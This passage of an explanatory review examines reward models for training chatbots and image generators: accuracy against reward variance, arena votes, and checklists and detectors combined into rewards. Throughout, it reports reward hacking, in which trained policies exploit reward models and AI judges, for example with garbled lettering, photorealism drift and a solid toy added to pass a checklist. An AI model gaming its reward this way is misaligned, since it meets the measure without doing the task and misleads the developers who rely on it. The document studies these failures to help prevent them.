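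Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse than this because they were mismatched with the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different network than the policy did. This happened even with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu policy. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

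Nobody knows whether this advice carries over to images. Arena's image reward model began as a vision-language model and FLUX.2-dev is an image generator, so the two have different origins. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes a reward model built on a diffusion transformer, the type of network that many image generators use. The reward model correctly predicted people's choices in 85.6% of the comparisons in one standard set, the highest of the reward models tested. But when the researchers used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, reward hacking appeared at about the same stage as with another reward model.

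Selection can only pick from what the policy already produces, while training can change what it produces. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the two using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version of it trained on a reward that a program can check. People labelled images for 398 new prompts. Overall, they found a correct image among up to three from the original model as often as the trained version got it right with one. For prompts that specified an object's position, however, they found a correct image among eight from the original model only 52% of the time, while the trained version got 92% right with one image. Better selection could not have closed that gap, because for many of these prompts none of the eight images was correct.

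*R-Align* (2026) also finds that accuracy correlates only weakly with the quality of the trained chatbots. It studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. When the score required sound reasons as well as a correct verdict, its correlation with chatbot quality was 0.947 on the HelpSteer3 dataset. A verdict can be right for a bad reason, such as the response's length, and training then reinforces that reason. A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs only a number, so researchers cannot apply this check to it directly.

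*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models match the preferences of individual people. Reward models' scores on the benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with their results after PPO training. For a benchmark made from Chatbot Arena data, the correlation was 0.03. The reported values suggest that the comparison covered only six reward models. If so, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

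### An accurate reward can train a policy slowly

Accuracy depends only on which of two outputs gets the higher reward, not on the size of the gap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show why the gap matters in reinforcement learning in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They measure it with reward variance, which for a given prompt is the average squared difference between the rewards of the policy's outputs and the mean of those rewards.

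Suppose a policy produces four bicycle pictures, A to D, each 25% of the time. People agree that A is best and D is worst. Two reward models rank all four correctly, so both are 100% accurate.

| Picture | Spread-out reward | Flat reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.505 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.495 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.480 |
| Reward variance | 0.085 | 0.0002 |
| Share of A after one training step | 27.6% | 25.1% |

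To calculate the last row, give each picture a log-weight, so that its probability is proportional to exp(log-weight). The standard policy-gradient rule changes each log-weight by

step size × probability × (reward − average reward).

Both reward models give an average reward of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the spread-out reward raises A's log-weight by 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.1, and the flat one raises it by 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. The policy would need about 20 steps with the flat reward to progress as far as it does in one step with the spread-out reward.

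In this example, the developer could fix the problem by stretching the flat rewards around their average until they matched the spread-out ones. This stops working when most of the reward model's range covers outputs the policy rarely makes. Suppose both models give an all-black picture a reward of 0. Stretching the flat rewards twentyfold would put that picture 10 points below the average of the others, and the rare batches that contain one would affect training far more than all the rest. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so a difference in units does not explain their results.

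They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, the minimum time needed to improve either the reward model's score or the true reward increases tenfold.

Another of their theorems shows that, for a simplified policy with a separate log-weight for every output, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The inaccurate reward works by scoring one excellent output far above all the others. The policy soon produces that output most of the time, so it hardly matters if the reward ranks the rest backwards.

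### Testing the theory on chatbots

Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. In place of human judgments, they used scores from a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on answer pairs labeled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from Pythia rather than from a public dataset of other models' answers. They made a sixth by flattening the true reward, which shrank the gaps between scores but kept the ranking of answers the same. The table shows three of the five trained models, the flattened reward, and the true reward.

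| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Even the unflattened true reward did worse than one of the imperfect reward models for the first couple of passes over the prompts. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy was negatively correlated with it. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

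The negative correlation for accuracy comes largely from the flattened reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so we can't tell from those five which matters more.

Accuracy also became more important later in training. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own answers gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking. This matters for arena data because most votes compare outputs from different AI models, so a developer would learn more by testing accuracy on pairs of answers from the policy about to be trained.

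High variance doesn't guarantee a better trained model either. In a further experiment with several policies and four public reward models, training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest increase in that model's own score, but not the largest true gain, because the model was too inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, which fits the finding by Malik and colleagues that a reward model has to suit the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors by their effect on training, since some help.

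The theory also helps explain why accuracy did comparatively well in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. They used their reward models only to rank answers, then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. Two reward models that ranked the answers identically would have produced the same training set, even if one gave them nearly equal scores and the other spread the scores widely. Best-of-N selection also uses only the ranking, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

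Image training often rescales rewards, which removes differences in units but not every difference in spread. Ban and colleagues divide each reward by its standard deviation over a whole batch of 48 prompts. Suppose a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 between prompts and 0.5 among pictures for the same prompt. The total standard deviation is √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06, so dividing by it leaves a spread of only 0.24 within a prompt, compared with 1 if the scores did not differ between prompts. Differences between prompts are partly arbitrary in a Bradley–Terry reward, but they could still weaken that reward's influence relative to the others in the mix.

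### Do more votes help?

Ban and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on more votes leads to a better image generator. They saved copies of Arena's image reward model at several points in its training and used each one to train FLUX.2-dev. The reward also included checklists for faithfulness and constraints, which were the same in every run. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained generator with the original on 1,000 prompts.

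| Votes used to train the reward model | Win rate of the policy against the original generator |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The researchers conclude that more preference data gives consistent gains. The difference between the first and last rows is too large to be sampling error, but the gains from one row to the next are less certain. Each win rate has a 95% interval of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the two middle results are indistinguishable, and the final 3.1-point gain could be partly luck.

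Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers report the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. Another run with the same votes might give a different result, and the intervals do not include that variation. The paper reports a result from its second judge, GPT-5.4, only for the policy in the last row, which won 56.1% of comparisons.

The reward model trained on the fewest votes, about 10,000, had gone through only ten or so updates of about 1,000 votes each when the researchers saved it. A network trained to completion on the same number of votes might have done better, so the low first result may reflect too little training as much as too few votes. The paper gives no held-out accuracy for the four copies, so it shows a link between the number of votes and the final policy but not that accuracy was the reason.

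A comparison with PickScore also suggests that the number of votes is only part of the explanation. PickScore learned from about 584,000 comparisons, and the same recipe with PickScore gave a win rate of 58.1%. That is slightly below the result for Arena's reward model after 100,000 votes, though the intervals overlap. Arena's much larger network may have learned more from each vote.

### Two judges, two winners

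Arena's reward model was trained on about ten times as many votes as PickScore, and an earlier version of Arena's model clearly beat PickScore on Multimodal RewardBench 2. If these advantages carried over to training, policies trained with Arena's model should be clearly better than those trained with PickScore.

Ban and colleagues trained a final version of FLUX.2-dev with each reward model, again using checklists. Two AI judges then compared both versions with the original generator.

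| Reward model used | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's | 66.0% (63.5% to 68.3%) | 57.2% (54.9% to 59.5%) |
| PickScore | 62.6% (60.0% to 65.1%) | 62.3% (60.1% to 64.4%) |

Both versions beat the original under both judges. The version trained with Arena's reward model did better under Gemini, and the one trained with PickScore, the older and smaller reward model, did better under GPT-5.4. The 95% intervals (in brackets) overlap under Gemini but not under GPT-5.4, so the difference in PickScore's favour is the clearer one.

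The disagreement recurs in other experiments on FLUX.2-dev. GPT-5.4 also gave the PickScore version a higher win rate in the preference-only runs and in both runs that the researchers merged into the final policy. It favoured the Arena version in three other recipes, including a simpler one with a faithfulness checklist but no constraint checklist. When the researchers applied that simpler recipe to Ideogram 4, the judges disagreed in the opposite direction. Gemini favoured the PickScore version, with a win rate of 52.4% against 40.1% for the Arena version, while GPT-5.4 favoured the Arena version by 57.9% to 45.1%.

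A developer who used only one of these judges would have been confident about which reward model was better, but the other judge's results contradict that conclusion. The judges also never compared the two policies with each other. One policy can do better against the original generator and still lose to the other, since the two may win on different prompts.

Live votes could settle which version people prefer, but Ban and colleagues report an Arena score for only one version of the final FLUX.2-dev policy.

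## What can be added to cover the gaps?

Developers can keep the preference reward for the qualities that votes measure well and add other rewards for the rest. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues tested this by combining Arena's image reward model with two checklists and a set of detectors for known exploits.

### Two checklists for one logo

One of the prompts asks for a round, ultra-modern logo for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV, with a space and science theme and no background. Before training, a language model turns a prompt like this into yes/no questions about what it requests. The eight questions for this prompt ask whether the picture is a logo, shows the name clearly, is round, has space elements, has science elements, looks ultra-modern, looks sophisticated and has no background. If the picture isn't a logo, it also fails the questions about the logo's features. An AI judge,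 Qwen3.6-27B, answers the questions, and the faithfulness reward is the share of "yes" answers.

A separate constraint checklist looks for things that should not be there. For the MaurzTV logo it has five questions:

- Does the picture show the exact name?
- Is the logo round?
- Is the background plain, white or transparent?
- Does the picture keep to a logo style instead of drifting towards photorealism?
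- Is it free of prominent objects, scenery or decoration that the prompt did not request?

Every prompt that the researchers treat as strict gets the last question, which can catch additions that the user never thought to forbid.

Suppose the policy draws a perfect logo in front of a starry sky. The picture passes seven of the eight faithfulness questions and scores 0.875. It fails two of the five constraint questions, those about the background and unrequested scenery, and scores 0.6, so the constraint checklist penalises the sky much more heavily. The name, the shape and the background appear on both checklists, so a mistake in any of them counts twice.

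The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, because a user who types "cat in red moccasins" may welcome some scenery. The language model labelled 31% of the training prompts strict, 44% neutral and 24% open. But a neutral prompt can also contain an explicit limit, and the formula ignores its constraint score. If the model labelled the bicycle prompt neutral, a passer-by would lower the reward only if the faithfulness checklist included a question about people.

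### Detectors for known exploits

The first policy, trained on the preference reward and both checklists, still produced garbled text and drifted towards photorealism. Ban and colleagues then wrote a detector for each fault and used the detectors to train a second policy.

The text detector has the judge check the picture for misspelt, meaningless or needlessly repeated lettering, whatever the prompt. The photorealism detector applies only when the prompt specifies another style. The judge compares the policy's picture with one that the untrained generator made from the same prompt, seeing the pair in both orders, and says which is more photorealistic. This is easier than deciding from one picture how much realism is too much. Both detectors apply to the MaurzTV logo.

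### Joining the parts

A checklist score runs from 0 to 1, while a Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed range. If the preference reward typically varies by 2 points between pictures and the checklist by 0.05, a plain sum is almost entirely preference. Ban and colleagues therefore standardise each part separately. They subtract its average over the batch and divide by its standard deviation, so that a score of +1 means one standard deviation above average. The total is

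total = preference + faithfulness + constraint,

where the constraint term is zero unless the prompt is strict. If a detector finds an exploit, any positive preference score becomes zero. A negative preference score stays as it is, and a picture without exploits gets no bonus.

Suppose a picture scores +1.5 for preference, −0.5 for faithfulness and 0 for constraints, for a total of +1.0. If the text detector finds garbled lettering, the preference score drops to zero and the total becomes −0.5.

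The change matters because the training algorithm compares pictures made from the same prompt. A second picture with clean lettering might score +0.6 for preference, −0.5 for faithfulness and 0 for constraints, a total of +0.1. Adding the detector switches training from favouring the garbled picture to favouring the clean one.

Beauty can still make up for missing content in the sum. In the example without garbled text, a picture with below-average faithfulness gets a total of +1.0. Adding a checklist reduces the reward the policy gets for trading content for beauty, but it doesn't rule out such trades.

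### Which parts help?

The table shows how often each trained version of FLUX.2-dev beat the original generator on 1,000 prompts. The preference reward is Arena's.

| Reward used for training | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
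| The same, plus detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two policies | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Combining preference with faithfulness gives the largest improvement under both judges. The constraint reward added 5.3 points under Gemini but only 0.4 under GPT-5.4. With PickScore as the preference reward, it added 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4. On Ideogram 4, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 15.2 points. The constraint reward probably helps, since all eight comparisons favour it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each policy comes from a single training run.

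The detectors did not clearly raise the win rate, but they changed which comparisons the policy won. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with detectors and 3% without them. The two policies also often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original generator on 204 prompts and the other on 234, with only 92 prompts in common. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the changes that training had made to the two policies' weights. The merged policy did better than either. On 791 outside prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, it won 60.1% of comparisons, compared with 56.3% for each of the two.

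How a developer combines the parts matters about as much as which parts they include. The next table compares each design choice with an alternative, again using Arena's reward model.

| Alternative | Choice in the final method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on every prompt | Constraints on strict prompts only | 60.5% → 64.2% | 55.5% → 56.1% |
| Detectors on every prompt | Detectors only where the fault matters | 55.9% → 63.5% | 50.0% → 56.7% |
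| Detectors add a reward for clean pictures | Detectors only cancel preference reward | 52.6% → 63.5% | 47.3% → 56.7% |

Applying constraints to every prompt made pictures plainer than users wanted. In one example, the constraints removed harmless detail and left a flat white background.

Rewarding clean pictures did the most damage. Ban and colleagues argue that a policy can then earn reward simply by satisfying the detectors. If the researchers standardised the added score like the others, that may have made the problem worse. If 2% of pictures contain garbled text, for example, a clean-or-not score has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a garbled picture falls 7 standard deviations below average. Avoiding a rare fault could then have outweighed everything else. On the outside prompts, the policy with added detector rewards won only 46.7% of comparisons and the one with constraints on every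 prompt won 49.9%, both below the 52.7% for preference-only training.

The evidence for standardising itself is weaker. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban et al., June 2026) compared a policy trained on separately standardised rewards with one trained on a plain sum. The standardised version won 51.3% of comparisons, which is within sampling error of a tie. When the researchers extracted the judge's assessment of faithfulness alone, the plain sum won 57.2%. Standardising seems to have changed the balance between beauty and faithfulness more than it improved the pictures overall.

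### Do people prefer the results?

The June paper also tested a simpler combination, PickScore plus a faithfulness checklist, on two older generators. On the paper's difficult prompts, the faithfulness score rose from 0.328 to 0.405 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.446 to 0.529 for FLUX.1-dev. Training on PickScore alone raised the scores only to 0.353 and 0.463. The best of these policies still failed nearly half of the requirements.

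The two rewards appear to help each other. On ordinary prompts, FLUX.1-dev's faithfulness rose by 10.5% when it trained on both, compared with 6.8% when it trained on the checklist alone for the same number of steps. The structure of the checklist also mattered. A policy whose checklist ignored the dependencies between questions won 45.8% of comparisons with the full version. A policy that used the same 15 general questions for every prompt did slightly better, but still lost to the full version by 3.4 points.

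In the human votes on Stable Diffusion, people saw two unlabelled pictures in random order and had to choose one. The combined policy won 1,218 of 1,899 votes (64.1%) against six alternatives. Its share falls to 60.0% if we exclude the policy trained on ImageReward, which lost 213 of 223 votes against it. Against the untrained generator, the combined policy won 55.9% of votes, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 59%.

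For the October method, Ban and colleagues entered policies for two generators on Arena's public site.

| Generator | Arena score before | Arena score after | Expected share of votes against its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202.1 ± 13 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1223.5 ± 13 | 53% |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, FLUX.2-dev gained between 50 and 88 points, so visitors clearly preferred the trained version. Ideogram 4 gained between 6 and 33 points. That made it the highest-rated open image generator on the September 4, 2026 leaderboard, but its advantage over the original is small.

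The detectors contributed little to these scores. FLUX.2-dev had reached 1190.3 without them, and the merged policy's further 12 points are within the margin of error. The Ideogram 4 policy used no detectors.

Ideogram 4 did have the extra reward for correct text. A vision-language model transcribes all the lettering in a picture without seeing the prompt, so it has no hint of what the text should say. A formula then compares the transcript with the requested words:

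text reward = 0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found.

For the MaurzTV logo, "MaurTV" would get most of the 0.3 for similarity and nothing else.

The live votes are the strongest evidence for the method because the voters were members of the public. But Arena employs all the researchers and supplied nearly everything else, including the votes behind the reward model, the training prompts, the method and the leaderboard. A policy trained on the prompts and tastes of Arena's visitors should do well with those visitors, but may do less well with professional designers.

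Live votes also don't measure whether a picture obeys its constraints. A voter may like the starry sky behind the MaurzTV logo, or not remember asking for a plain background. The 69-point gain could have come entirely from more attractive pictures. Both live FLUX.2-dev policies had trained with the constraint checklist, so their scores don't show how much the checklist contributed. Ban and colleagues could measure its contribution by entering a policy trained without it and comparing the votes on strict prompts.

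### Learning the checklist from votes

Ban and colleagues' language model writes a new checklist for every prompt. Kao and colleagues instead learn one set of general rules from human choices. They start with 256 pairs of pictures and ask a vision-language model to explain why people preferred one picture in each pair. The explanations become candidate rules. An AI judge then scores both pictures on every rule, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the votes, dropping rules that add little. The researchers look at pairs that the rules still get wrong, generate new rules from them and repeat the process. The final reward is

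reward = sum of (rule's weight × judge's probability of answering "yes").

The rules improved a small judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. It agreed with people on 58.0% of pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 when scoring one picture at a time, with ties counting as half. With the learned rules, it agreed on 62.5%, about three percentage points more than HPSv3. On HPSv3's own test set, however, its accuracy with the rules was only 63.9%, about ten points below HPSv3's.

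The rules also worked better than HPSv3 as a training reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 71.6 on short TIIF prompts after training on the rules, compared with 68.8 after training on HPSv3. Training on the rules also raised its UniGenBench++ score from 61.0 to 62.7, whereas training on HPSv3 lowered it. In a small study, 30 people chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. They picked the one from the rule-trained model 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A different set of 20 prompts could change that figure considerably.

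General rules are easy to inspect and reuse, but they can't cover details specific to one prompt, such as a silver earring. The 15 general questions in *Arena-T2I Hard* did worse than prompt-specific ones, though the general questions' weights had not been fitted to votes. Directly comparing learned rules with prompt-specific checklists would show whether fitting the weights or tailoring the questions matters more.

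*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also extracts rules from human choices but gives them to a judge that compares two pictures. The preferred picture gets a fixed positive reward and the other a fixed negative one, so a policy cannot gain by pushing a score higher. The rules raised three judges' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points on four tests. The weakest judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained most on two tests, and GPT-5 on the other two. A frozen judge can still have flaws that a policy learns to exploit, even when its verdict is only a win or a loss.

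### Training one network on votes and ratings

A developer can also try to repair the reward model itself. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models for chatbots on two kinds of data at once. One part of the final layer learns from choices between answers, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Another learns to predict separate ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, using a squared-error loss. Both parts use the same internal representation of an answer, so learning to rate correctness can also change how the network predicts votes.

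With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, adding the ratings raised the vote-based score's average accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2% to 71.0%. Accuracy improved most on safety, from 66.2% to 81.1%. On difficult chat questions it rose from 37.5% to 44.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The joint model also held up better when Zhang and colleagues optimised answers for its score. During reinforcement learning, answer quality rose slowly and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but kept rising with the joint model. It kept rising even when the researchers used only the joint model's vote-based score, so the ratings had improved the shared representation. Training two separate models and averaging their scores worked less well. The average was worse than the ordinary reward model alone at picking the best of many answers, because the model trained on ratings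 was weak.

These experiments measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter reward model rather than human raters, and that model was trained on the same collection of comparisons that supplied the test prompts. The approach also needs ratings of the right qualities. Scores for correctness and verbosity might not train a network to detect a passer-by that an image prompt had forbidden. Nobody has tested joint training on arena votes for images.

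### Checks for text and web pages

When a program can check exactly whether a response follows a text instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", it can also supply the reward, and a policy can earn that reward only by following the instruction. The evidence is indirect for constraints that need interpretation. Checklists helped AI judges in Wen and colleagues' benchmark, but the experiment did not include training a chatbot on those judgments.

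Web pages combine appearance with functions that a computer can test. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write multi-page websites. A site that lacks required files or fails to build gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, a vision-language model scores screenshots of the site from 0 to 5, and the reward is higher if the site runs without errors. Answers that put their planning in the required format get a small extra reward.

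Unlike Ban and colleagues' sum, this zero means that good looks can't make up for a site that doesn't build. The share of sites that displayed properly rose from 30.56% to 95.89%, and a separate measure of whether they worked as requested rose from 1.59% to 29.21%. The gap probably reflects what the reward checks. A button that does nothing may produce no error message, so a site can look good and run without errors but still not work as requested.

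*AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses six automatic checks and a visual checklist for posters and dashboards written as code. The automatic checks test, for example, whether the required text appears, everything fits on the page and charts contain the right data. A chart must use a specified charting library, so the policy gets no credit for drawing something that only looks like a chart. *AesCode* standardises each reward separately, as in the image work.

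The 8-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 51.9 to 82.9. Half of that score comes from checks that also served as training rewards, so it partly measures how well the model learned to pass those checks. The 31.1-point gain in visual quality is better evidence because it was measured with a separately written checklist that agreed closely with people's rankings. Some of the improvement came from training on 3,000 examples written with GPT-5.5 before reinforcement learning.

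### Checklists have blind spots too

A checklist is also an imperfect reward, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. One of Ban and colleagues' prompts asks for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The policy trained on preference and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse to the table. A solid toy makes it easier for a judge to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture contains toys, but it contradicts the prompt. The constraint checklist is meant to discourage such additions, but its questions also come from a language model, and nobody has audited the faithfulness questions for errors.

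The judge also misses failures. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared AI judges with a human annotator. Qwen3-VL-32B recognized 99% of the requirements that a picture met but caught only 49% of those the picture failed. Training with that judge would reward many missing details. Qwen3.5-27B, the paper's chosen judge, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 81% to 85% of failures. Both still missed at least 15%, and a policy can learn which kinds of failure they miss.

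In the October method, Qwen3.6-27B answers both checklists and runs the detectors, and Arena's reward model also started from it. If Qwen cannot detect a certain fault, every part of the reward may miss it. The gains under Gemini and GPT-5.4 make it unlikely that the policy succeeded only by exploiting Qwen's errors, and the live votes make it even less likely. But all of these tests measure which picture is better overall, so they could miss a small fault that Qwen consistently misses.

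Detectors cover only exploits that somebody has already noticed. A policy that is no longer rewarded for those may find others, and the developer then has to inspect its pictures again.

Combining different rewards still makes them harder to exploit. Meaningless lettering may raise the preference reward, but the text detector can cancel the gain, and a wooden horse that raises the score on one checklist can lower it on the other. This works best when the rewards have unrelated weaknesses, as a program that compares spellings and a network trained on votes probably do.

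The published accuracy figures may overstate how reliable a checklist is during training. The human annotator checked pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which had not been trained against the judge. A policy rewarded for each "yes" over thousands of pictures may make mistakes that the judge is worse at catching. Ban and colleagues could measure this by asking people to answer the same checklists for the trained policy's pictures, starting with strict prompts such as the one for the MaurzTV logo.
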